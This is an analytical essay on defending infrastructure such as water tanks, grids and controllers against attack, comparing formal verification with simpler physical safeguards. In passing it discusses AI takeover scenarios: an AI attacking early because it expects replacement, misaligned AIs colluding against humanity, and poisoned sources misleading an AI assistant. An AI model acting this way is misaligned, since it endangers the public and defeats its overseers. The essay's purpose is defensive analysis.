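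Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks verified tools can't do everything that people want from AI. If they could, there would be less reason to build the dangerous kind. He long maintained Hypothesis, a program that tests Python software with randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, he says he likes formal verification and broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but that this can't replace work on the safety of general AI.

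One of his reasons is that he doesn't expect explicitly written software to outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Where it does, people should use the software, but other tasks will remain and someone will have to deal with their risks. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work an AI could do if it were limited to tasks with formally verifiable answers. If that fraction is small, a ban on everything else would be extremely expensive, and companies would have a strong motive to evade it.

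Aguirre argues that a chief executive whose competitors make faster and better decisions with AGI has to use it too, as does a military commander whose enemy has it. As the AI's advice keeps proving good, the human's job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". A power company might verify every breaker on its network and still have a board that approves whatever its general-purpose AI recommends.

Hatfield-Dodds's other reason is that a tool can easily become an agent, an AI that acts by itself. Someone asks the tool for the best action, written as commands for a robot. A simple program sends the commands to the robot, reports the result to the tool and asks for the next action. The loop takes a few lines of code, and the person who writes it doesn't need the toolmaker's permission.

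At the water tank, however, the loop would achieve little, because the monitor would still take over at 122 centimetres whatever command the loop sent the pump. Hatfield-Dodds is right about all the robots, bank accounts and email addresses that have no such limit.

Omohundro has replied that no one needs to give up machine learning. A powerful AI could accept only formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and he believes this would solve any problem that people want solved "just as well". This is very hard to believe for problems that people can't state formally, which include many of the things a company wants from a chatbot. He also notes that restricting AI would be simpler if powerful systems needed trillion-dollar data centres, but that small models running on phones may soon be able to cause harm. He takes this as a reason to build infrastructure that AI can't subvert,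 but it also makes it harder to ensure that everyone sticks to the safe design.

Competition is a more serious problem for ARIA's original gatekeeper plan than for its verified firewall, because the gatekeeper plan needed the major players to cooperate. But the firewall can't protect anyone outside it from unrestricted AI.

### Nearly useless, or helpful but not enough

Yudkowsky and Soares write that hardening the world against even the most foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity has ever done, and that "it almost surely wouldn't work." They think people can realistically stop a rogue superintelligence only before anyone creates it. Demski's position is close to theirs, since he expects a superintelligence to find a better way of killing people than any that people can think of. Byrnes is less absolute, doubting that resilience will solve the problem but not dismissing it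 as useless.

The strong claim depends heavily on how much more capable the attacker is. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists questions the book doesn't settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If "superintelligence" means something that can get around any defence, then no defence works by definition, but the first AI that tries to take over may be much less capable than that.

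The Observatory describes both a patient AI that accumulates power over years and a "blitz" by an AI that is, for example, superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. The second kind of AI might attack early despite poor odds because it expects its developers to replace it within months, or because it overestimates its chances. Ordinary security hardening could well defeat such an attack.

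The Observatory therefore holds the weak claim. It doubts that anyone can harden everything an AI might use. Even an AI trying only to kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into submission could choose among existing weapons, poisoned food and water, nuclear plants and hacked cars. The Observatory still welcomes attempts to harden the world, including a RAND paper on safeguards against superintelligence, though it finds the paper's details unconvincing. It welcomes them because a defence at the point of attack, if it worked, would protect against every source of dangerous AI, including a hostile state or an openly released model stripped of its safeguards, whereas making one company's AI behave well would not.

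A commenter on the Observatory's essay had argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the number of AGIs capable of improving themselves would keep growing unless someone prevented it. He thought defences like Buterin's would work against AGI but not against an AI that could invent and strategise at a truly superhuman level. He therefore expected them to improve safety for "months to years", which he thought might be crucial.

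Kokotajlo also belongs in this camp, although his scenario ends badly. He agrees with Buterin that preparation could foil any particular attack strategy, and that more time would leave more room for defensive technology. He even expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. Buterin sees some value in that, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has good reason not to risk an attack that is likely to fail even partially.

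Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether anyone will be able to mount the defence. Kokotajlo thinks that defenders whose AI is six months behind will probably lose, because the leading AI will think of something they missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months. Davidson answered that a six-month lead hardly matters, because attackers, like everyone else, need years to deploy physical infrastructure.

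Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, which is partly why he wants advanced AI to be widely available. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, warned that wide availability won't help if all the AIs are misaligned, because they may cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson wasn't convinced, since any one of the AIs could betray the others and make a deal with people instead.

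Both Buterin and Kokotajlo want governments to act on AI development itself. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and points out that some of the technology for securing computers would also help to verify the treaty. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern AGI development together, and thinks this has a reasonable chance of working even if attack is generally easier than defence.

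## The case for simpler protection, and the attacks now seen

Many engineers and officials want the same result as the backers of guaranteed-safe AI, but would use simpler methods. They would limit what any computer can do to a plant, whoever controls it. This involves physical limits on the equipment, staff who can run it by hand, fewer internet connections and strong passwords. They would also give any AI that operators use little authority and make its decisions easy to undo.

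At the water tank, two floats wired directly to the pump's motor could switch it on at 122 centimetres and keep it on until 200. This is the rule from the proof, so the water still never drops below 100, but no message from the internet can change the height of a float. An overflow pipe would prevent the flood that the specification didn't rule out. Floats can stick, so somebody has to test them, and an electrician has to make sure the computer can't override them.

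### Putting the worst failures out of a computer's reach

For thirty years, defenders have answered each new kind of cyberattack with a new defence. Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that they can't rely on keeping this up now that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper. Steffenson manages research on sabotage at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's alternative, *consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering*, starts from the damage an operator could not accept, whereas ordinary security work starts from flaws in the operator's software.

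Steffenson outlines three steps. At the tank, they might go like this:

1. The engineers identify the functions that cannot fail. The town can manage without online billing for a month, but the fire brigade needs its 100 centimetres of water.
2. They find out exactly how the plant delivers those functions. They follow the water back from the hydrant to the pump, the pump's power supply, its controller, and the modem that a contractor fitted years ago. Then they ask how somebody who had taken over every computer on that path would empty the tank. The obvious way is to keep the pump off while the control-room screen shows a full tank.
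3. They redesign the plant so that no computer can cause the worst failures. The floats start the pump whatever the controller does, and a bell on a float of its own rings when the water is low, whatever the screen shows.

Engineers using this method assume that the attacker already controls the network. This is a harsher assumption than the one behind Omohundro's proofs, which cover only a stated class of adversaries. But it makes the engineers' work easier here, because they don't have to verify any software or guess what an intruder will try. They still need a model of the water, and neither the floats nor the verified backup could cope with a burst main.

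Steffenson wants operators to limit the consequences of any attack, however sophisticated, but doesn't want them to disconnect everything. The essay also argues that a single redesign increasingly compares well with open-ended spending on monitoring and analysts. It gives no figures for this, and the laboratory has promoted such redesigns for more than a decade.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, an Institute for Security and Technology project on the services that keep people alive, expects that effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its paper *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* calls for the resilience of physical operations to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. The paper doesn't argue for simpler protection alone,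 since its 18 recommendations also include using AI to defend plants.

Physical limits work best when the danger is one quantity in one place. On a power grid, every breaker can be in a permitted position and the combination can still black out a city. A device like a float switch cannot detect this, so someone has to calculate which combinations are safe. That makes the case for proving the calculation correct much stronger.

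### Keeping AI's authority small

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They conclude that the best defences rarely consist of improving the AI model alone. One of the patterns they recommend is *bounded deployment*, in which the operator limits an AI's authority, connections and how much damage it could do. If a water company used an AI to plan its pumping, for example, the AI would have narrow permissions and reach other systems only through controlled tools. Engineers could roll back its changes, and at certain points it would have to wait for a person's approval.

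At the tank, the AI could propose tomorrow's pumping schedule, and the operator could approve it or go back to yesterday's. But going back to the old schedule doesn't replace water that has already gone, so the floats are still necessary to protect the town.

Human approval can also fail. In an example from the review, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals, incident tickets and supplier notes. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The person on duty is short of time and tired of alerts, so they accept it. The assistant didn't need permission to operate the grid, because a person carried out its advice.

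A check on the switching action itself would catch the mistake no matter who proposed the action. Thapa and colleagues' priorities include limits on what an AI can do, runtime monitoring and safe fallbacks, which are also the main parts of the Simplex architecture. Both sides want a simple mechanism between the AI and the equipment, but they disagree about when it needs a proof.

The grid example is hypothetical, and there is little evidence on how AI failures might spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues found only 23 sources on this, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders.

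In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) address dependence on AI as well as attacks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI is becoming essential to managing power, transport and communications, while AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure in either could affect the other. They also expect AI to replace staff, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course.

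They don't oppose using AI in infrastructure, but they want operators to apply established resilience practices now, before the systems become too expensive to change. Their main precedent is a set of large outages at cloud companies, which happened after they had warned in an earlier paper about relying on so few providers. The outages are reasonable evidence about the risks of concentration, but weaker evidence about AI that operates pumps and breakers.

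### How intruders got into water and energy systems

In late July 2026, US water companies began to report losing control of some of their equipment. Intruders had used the internet to reach *programmable logic controllers*, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, operate it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

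The intruders didn't need much skill. An analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that many of the controllers had weak passwords or none. The cybersecurity agency CISA warned that even well-run companies should check their connections, because operators, suppliers and contractors had installed mobile modems that might not appear in anyone's records. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA* that the agency knew of more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July.

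The attacks did limited harm. Some towns told residents to boil their water, and some companies ran their plants by hand for a sustained period. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe. It also reports attacks on more than 30 community systems in Minnesota.

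A related campaign has received less attention but is more worrying. The FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group that has disrupted controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March. This group also got in through badly configured controllers on the open internet, but it changed the controllers' programs and the data on operators' screens. At one site, the altered program kept doing its normal work while overriding the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The group also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a plant could become dangerous without anybody noticing.

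Neither account attributes the intrusions to AI. In August, however, US agencies warned of an "active threat" from AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, according to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. The attackers, whom the agencies didn't identify, were searching for exposed controllers and developing ways to exploit them. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt plants later.

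Other attackers have used AI against utilities' office systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*, citing the security company Dragos, describes an attempt to take over a local water utility with help from commercial AI tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attempt was part of a campaign against Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that in June 2026 a suspected ransomware operator used Anthropic's Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility.

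The most automated case began on 1 July. Paubox, an email-security company, citing the technology news site The Register, describes suspected state-linked attackers who used publicly available AI tools. In four days, their AI agents compromised 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation then expanded to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Paubox's account doesn't establish that the attackers breached those companies, and it mentions no disruption to power supplies.

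A small British electricity generator shut down for four days in July after an attack, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). The Telegraph reported the link to Iran, which the UK government has not publicly confirmed. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply and that nobody has disclosed which devices the hackers reached.

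### Which protection would have stopped them

The public accounts are detailed enough to sort some of these cases:

| Attack | Way in | Reported effect | AI used? | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water controllers, July 2026 | Exposed controllers, often with weak or no passwords | Flooding, lost pressure, manual operation | Not reported | Basic security |
| Iranian-affiliated group, from March 2026 | Exposed, badly configured controllers | Safety functions disabled, some disruption and financial loss | Not reported | Basic security, or a verified component in front of the controller |
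| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Exposed controllers and known flaws | Reconnaissance | Yes | Basic security |
| Campaign that reached energy companies, July 2026 | Compromised user accounts earlier in the campaign | Stolen personnel records | Yes | Possibly stronger logins |
| Mexican water utility, 2025–26 | The utility's office network | Attempted takeover | Yes | Unclear |
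| UK generator, July 2026 | Not public | Four-day shutdown | Not known | Unclear |

Basic security would probably have been enough in every case where the way into the controllers is known. A verified firewall would have kept the intruders out, but so would an ordinary one, and neither helps a company that doesn't know about the modem. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a CyberScoop opinion piece by three security experts, puts the share of US water systems without even basic security at about 80%.

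A verified component would do less against stolen accounts. The tank's remote link would accept messages from an intruder logged in as an engineer, just as it would from the burglar with the stolen laptop. A login that requires more than a password might be better protection here.

None of these cases clearly called for a verified controller. In the Iranian-affiliated campaign, one might not have helped at all, because the intruders replaced the program, and a proof about the old program doesn't apply to the new one. The FBI and EPA recommend the much simpler measure of setting the physical switch found on many controllers to "run", which blocks changes to the program. A verified controller would need a similar lock, since an intruder could otherwise delete the verified part.

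This evidence supports starting with the simpler approach. It is much weaker evidence that the simpler approach will be enough, because intruders who can get in easily have no reason to try anything harder. If every water company disconnected its controllers and fixed its passwords, the remaining attacks would be the ones that get through ordinary firewalls, and verified components might then help significantly. These attackers were also people whose aims, as far as anyone can tell, were limited to disruption, theft and preparation, so their methods are a poor guide to what a rogue AI trying to do as much damage as possible would attempt.

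### What AI adds for attackers

The experts Sabin interviewed in August thought that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers break into utilities. Attackers used to have to buy the equipment or study its manuals, and AI reduces the time and expertise they need. Paubox cites a similar finding from Verizon's 2026 review of data breaches, that fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved techniques with one known precedent or none. If the experts are correct, the familiar defences are still the right ones, but operators have less time to install them.

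Frenos, a security company, tested how well AI can plan attacks on industrial systems such as water-treatment software, as reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. They gave each model an objective and information about a possible target, and the model had to put together the steps.

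| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.)

These are tests of planning, so a 90% success rate doesn't mean the models could shut down nine plants out of ten. Frenos gave the models information that a real attacker would have to gather, and no plant staff were there to respond. A plan that relies on an exposed controller would also fail if the company had disconnected that controller. But the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better tools around the models could have improved their results.

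Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to interpret. Three frontier models did surprisingly worse than a model anyone can download, perhaps because they were less capable at this task or refused some of the requests. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security testing for industrial systems. The figures may still be right, but the difference between 32% and 36% is too uncertain to base a policy on.

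### Fixing flaws instead of proving their absence

Defenders can use the same abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. According to Steffenson, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

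Repairing flaws as AI finds them is an alternative to proof as well as a complement. A company that does this can keep its existing software and doesn't have to write a formal specification, which is a large advantage with old systems. But as with testing, no one can tell from the number of flaws repaired how many are left.

How much Glasswing achieves depends partly on how long defenders have the better model to themselves. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, about two months later, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. There is also some doubt about how much Mythos changed. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If that is right, Mythos improved more at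 exploiting flaws, the skill attackers need most, than at finding them.

A repair also has to reach the equipment to be useful. Manufacturers no longer issue security updates for many old controllers, and the FBI and EPA say that attackers routinely target these. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, also describes hundreds of exposed water controllers that contractors may have connected without the utilities' knowledge. Where a fix exists, installing or even testing it may interrupt a service that has to run continuously. Glasswing will therefore probably help secure web browsers sooner than pumps.

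Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), reported that organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, a rush that can itself cause glitches.

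But only the National Security Agency's outage directly supports the point, because the US director of national intelligence attributed it to such patching. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. These outages show that a rushed patch can bring down an important system, but not how often this happens or whether the attacks that patching prevents would have been worse.

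### When manual operation is too slow

Supporters of verification can reply that the simpler approach relies on people reacting in time and on repairs keeping up with newly found flaws, and that AI makes both harder.

Suppose the water company has no floats, and an intruder switches the tank's pump off when the water is at $h$ centimetres. The town can draw 2 centimetres a minute, and the pump takes up to ten minutes to start. To keep the water above 100 whatever the town does, somebody must reach the pump and switch it on by hand within

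$$t = \frac{h - 100}{2} - 10$$

minutes. If the tank is at 200 centimetres, they have 40 minutes. At 150 they have 15, and at 122 they have one. They also have to know that something is wrong, and in July the intruders took away the operators' view of their equipment. An automatic backup can take over at 122 centimetres, but a person who lives half an hour away cannot.

A bigger tank would give them more time, and the floats would make the race unnecessary. The reply is more convincing for a power grid, where operators must balance supply and demand continuously. Even there, manual operation can help restore power after a failure, although it may be too slow to prevent one.

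The FBI and EPA found that the damage at each site in the July attacks depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation, and they advise companies to practise it. But Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers assume AI will soon do essential work permanently, training and careers in that work could collapse, leaving too few people who know how to do it. A company that wants to rely on manual operation will have to keep paying people to learn a job that a machine normally does.

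Steffenson shares the complaint about patching, since patching is part of the treadmill. The two sides differ on how to get off it. A verified firewall removes a whole class of flaws at once, and it can protect an old controller that nobody will update. Its developers have to renew the proof whenever they change the software, though AI may make that much easier. Floats and overflow pipes need neither patches nor proofs, but they can't decide which power lines to disconnect in a storm. A company that leaves such decisions to software because no person is fast enough has a much better reason to want a proof than the owner of a water tank does.

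## Whether a proof still holds when the system is attacked

A safety proof derives a conclusion from assumptions about a system and its surroundings. Even if the reasoning is correct, an attacker may be able to make one of the assumptions false, and the proof then no longer guarantees its conclusion. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to know what it assumes and how hard each assumption would be for an attacker to violate.

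### A tank that must not overflow

The town's tank in the earlier example was in danger of running dry. Consider a larger storage tank with the opposite problem, where the water must stay below 9 metres or it will flood the pump house next door. The tank has straight sides and a floor of 100 square metres. At most 0.5 cubic metres of water flows in each second, so the level rises by at most

$$\frac{0.5}{100} = 0.005 \text{ metres per second.}$$

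The main controller, an AI, decides how far to open the inlet. A monitor reads the tank's level every 10 seconds. If the reading is 8.65 metres or higher, the monitor shuts a backup valve on the inlet pipe. The valve takes 60 seconds to close, and only an engineer at the tank can open it again.

The threshold is 8.65 metres because the water can rise 0.3 metres while the valve closes and 0.05 metres between readings, and 9 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 8.65. If the last reading before the monitor acts is just below 8.65, the level is below 8.70 at the next reading ten seconds later, and still below 9 when the valve has closed.

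The AI's commands appear nowhere in this argument. An intruder could take over the AI and hold the inlet wide open for a week, and the water would still stay below 9 metres. The engineers don't have to guess what the intruder will try or how clever the intruder is. (The intruder could also keep the inlet shut and leave the town without water, because this specification covers only overflowing.)

The same argument gives a general formula for the level that the water can approach:

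$$h_{\max} = \theta + \frac{Q}{A}\,(T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{close}}) + e$$

Here $\theta$ is the threshold, $Q$ the greatest inflow, $A$ the floor area, $T_{\text{read}}$ the time between readings, $T_{\text{close}}$ the time the valve takes to close, and $e$ how far below the true level the gauge may read. The design assumes that $e$ is zero. Most of these quantities are things an attacker could try to change:

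| What the attacker does | Level the water can reach | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the AI, or crashes it | Just under 9 m | Yes |
| Makes the gauge read 1 m low | 10 m | No |
| Delays the readings to one a minute | 9.25 m | No |
| Damages the valve so that it takes two minutes to close | 9.3 m | No |
| Opens a second inlet of the same size | 9.35 m | No |
| Freezes the reading at 5 m | No limit | No |
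| Rewrites the monitor's program | No limit | No |

With the reading frozen at 5 metres and the inlet fully open, the water rises from 5 metres to the limit in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

Ordinary gauge errors are easy to allow for. If the gauge is never more than 5 centimetres out, the engineers can lower the threshold to 8.60 metres. A lower threshold doesn't protect against someone who can choose the error. The monitor could reject impossible readings, such as a drop of several metres in ten seconds, but an attacker who knows the model will hold the reading steady, which looks like a tank with equal flows in and out.

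A second gauge, of a different kind and on its own wire, helps much more. If the monitor always uses the higher reading, the proof holds as long as one of the two gauges is right. An attacker with access to only one gauge can still make it read high and shut off the supply, but can't flood the pump house.

The proof also assumes that someone who controls the AI can't alter the monitor. If the AI and the monitor run on the same computer, that assumption needs its own proof.

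### What the HACMS hackers could and couldn't do

DARPA's HACMS programme tried to provide this kind of separation. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme began by paying professional hackers, the "red team", to break into ordinary vehicles. The team had six weeks and full access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. The hackers could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

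The programme also used cars and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, the red team could have crashed the original helicopter or sent it anywhere.

Researchers then rebuilt the software in three phases of 18 months, and the red team attacked the results:

| Phase | What the researchers added | What the red team was given | Result |
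|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quadcopter software with proofs that it is memory-safe, drops every unauthenticated or malformed message, and eventually acts on every valid one that arrives | Six weeks, all code and documents, wireless attacks only | No way in |
| 2 | The seL4 kernel, to separate critical software from an ordinary Linux system running a camera application | The same, plus full control of the Linux system | Camera application destroyed, flight unaffected |
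| 3 | A verified "geofence" that keeps the aircraft inside a set area, protected by seL4 | Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera module | Helicopter stayed inside its area |

(A *memory-safe* program can't read or write outside the memory it is entitled to use, which rules out many common ways of hijacking software.)

The phase 2 result is the most relevant to the tank. The researchers assumed that the attack on the camera software had succeeded and asked whether the attacker could get any further. In February 2017, they repeated this on the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. The geofence works much like the tank's monitor, since it overrides the rest of the software.

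The researchers assumed in their proofs that the hardware was correct, that attackers couldn't touch it and that the cryptography was strong. The proofs did not cover radio jamming or much of the helicopter's code. The developers had proofs about the kernel and its configuration, but their argument for the security of the whole aircraft was partly informal. A hijacked camera could also send false data to the flight-planning software. This is the same kind of weakness as the tank's gauge, although the software does check the data.

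Six weeks without a break-in is good evidence that the system is secure, but it isn't a proof, and an AI might find a flaw that the red team missed. Given the proofs, that flaw would have to be in the unverified code or the assumptions, and the red team was useful mainly for searching those.

Concentrating on remote attacks also makes sense for infrastructure. Fisher and her co-authors point out that one remote attack can hit many systems over a wide area at once, whereas physical attacks on the same scale take far more resources. A gang would struggle, for example, to flood a thousand pump houses in one night if it had to visit each one.

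### What seL4's proofs cover

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have proved that it does only what its specification allows. They have also proved that a program running on it cannot gain more access than the system's policy gives it, change data that the policy protects, or read another program's data without permission. On some processors, the correctness proof extends to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

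These proofs don't cover *timing channels*, through which a program can work out a secret from how long some operation takes. The proof about the program that sets up the system at start-up applies to a model of that program, not to its code. The proofs also assume that the proof checker is correct, according to Heiser (2020), one of the kernel's designers.

The kernel has a strong record under attack. In addition to the HACMS tests, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, in 2021 and challenged attendees to steal it, and the seL4 project reports that they failed. This is weaker evidence than the red team's test, because the account omits how long the attendees had and what access they were given.

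At the storage tank, seL4 could keep an intruder who controls the AI away from the monitor. But seL4 enforces whatever policy the engineers write. If a contractor gives the AI permission to adjust the monitor's threshold, perhaps to make maintenance easier, the kernel will correctly allow the AI to change it.

### Dickson's objection and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers can prove things about a program because it is made of symbols, but the models that describe a car or a power plant are simplified and uncertain. Dickson therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of how AI systems behave, over short periods. Collecting the data to set up a detailed model may be even harder.

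He also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspection.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance lander. The guarantee covered its software but not the landing, or even a short circuit or defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

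The Mars lander example is convincing about accidents, but nobody is trying to make a lander fail. An attacker on another continent can reach a plant's software much more easily than its transistors, so software probably accounts for far more than 20% of the danger from remote attackers.

The storage tank is a fair test of the wider argument. Dickson is right that the theorem is about $h$, $Q$ and $A$, and that real water is under no obligation to obey it. But the model doesn't approximate how the water behaves. It sets limits, and the conclusion covers everything within them for as long as they hold, which could be decades. The relationship between the proof and the world is

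$$\Pr(\text{overflow}) \le \Pr(\text{some assumption fails}) \le \sum_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that assumption $i$ fails. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.1% chance that the gauge reads low, a 0.2% chance that the valve sticks, and a 0.05% chance that too much water gets in. If those are the only assumptions that can fail, the chance of an overflow is at most 0.35%, even if the failures are connected.

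That figure is an estimate, as Dickson would predict. The proof contributes the list of failures that the engineers have to worry about. But the percentages mean very little against an attacker, because someone who can reach the gauge will make it read low on purpose.

The inspection Dickson asks for is also manageable here. It takes a tape measure, a stopwatch for the valve and a visit every few months, since valves get stiff. Nobody can inspect every transistor in a modern processor this way, so his objection is stronger for more complicated machines.

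Some of the narrower proposals can be defended by replying that Dickson attacked only the most ambitious ones. His objection mostly doesn't apply to a guarantee about who can log in to a machine, because that guarantee is about code. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. The objection still applies to these, because somebody would have to show that every way of opening the case triggers the erasure, including ways nobody has tried yet.

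Readers of Dickson's essay also discussed computer chips, which people design to be predictable. One pointed out that engineers formally verify small parts of a chip but still rely on random simulation for the whole, and that proving one division circuit correct took seven and a half hours of computing. A defender replied that the tools mostly use brute-force search, and that AI could instead formalise the designers' reasons for thinking the chip works. Another said that engineers can combine proofs by using what one proof guarantees as an assumption in the next.

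Combining proofs works well for part of the tank's control system. The kernel guarantees that the AI can't alter the monitor, which is what the monitor's proof assumes. But the chain of proofs eventually depends on something a person has to measure, such as the accuracy of the gauge, which no theorem guarantees.

Omohundro's answer is to prove security only against a stated class of adversaries, and it handles this better than the other replies. For the tank, the class is everyone who can give the AI any commands they like but can't affect the gauge, the monitor, the valve or the maximum inflow. The proof holds against everyone in the class, including a superintelligence. But a more capable attacker may be able to get outside the class by finding a way to affect one of those parts, for example by persuading an engineer to recalibrate the gauge. The Iranian-affiliated group that attacked US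 plants in 2026 rewrote the controllers' own programs, so it would have been outside the class wherever the monitor ran on one of those controllers.

### Flaws in chips and in cryptography

Proofs about software also assume that the processor behaves as its designers describe. Errors can enter here, as they did in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. In 2011, the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his team had found in various compilers by feeding them random programs. CompCert's bugs were in its model of the hardware and in a part that nobody had verified. In the verified parts, the team found none of the errors that turned up in every other compiler.

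Real chips have flaws as well. Meltdown, which became public in 2018, let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the operating system's private memory even if the operating system had no bugs. Rowhammer, known since 2014, is more worrying for the tank because a program that repeatedly accesses some memory cells can change neighbouring ones, which might hold the monitor's threshold. A correct kernel can't prevent this by itself, because the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents.

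The cryptography behind many proofs became less certain in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography behind internet security while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected.

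The US National Security Agency had already told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to those standards. In its warning, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency notes that critical infrastructure depends on cryptography too. The cryptographer Valsorda, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), infers from the warning's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Neither company has confirmed this.

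After such a discovery, it is still true that the town tank's remote link rejects every message without a valid signature, as its proof shows. But if the link uses one of the weak schemes, an attacker may be able to compute a valid signature without the key, and the link will accept the message. Neither rechecking the proof nor testing the software would reveal anything wrong. Omohundro's class for this link excluded anyone who could break the signature scheme, and that exclusion may now be much less safe.

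The storage tank doesn't have this problem if a wire connects the gauge to the monitor. If the gauge sends signed readings by radio, someone who can forge the signatures can choose $e$, and the water level has no upper limit. This is a good reason to choose designs whose proofs need fewer assumptions, even when all the assumptions look safe.

A proof that lists its assumptions at least makes the repair easier to plan. The water company can look up which signature scheme each link relies on and replace the affected schemes. But post-quantum signatures are longer, so the company may also have to change the message format, the code that reads it, and the proof about that code.

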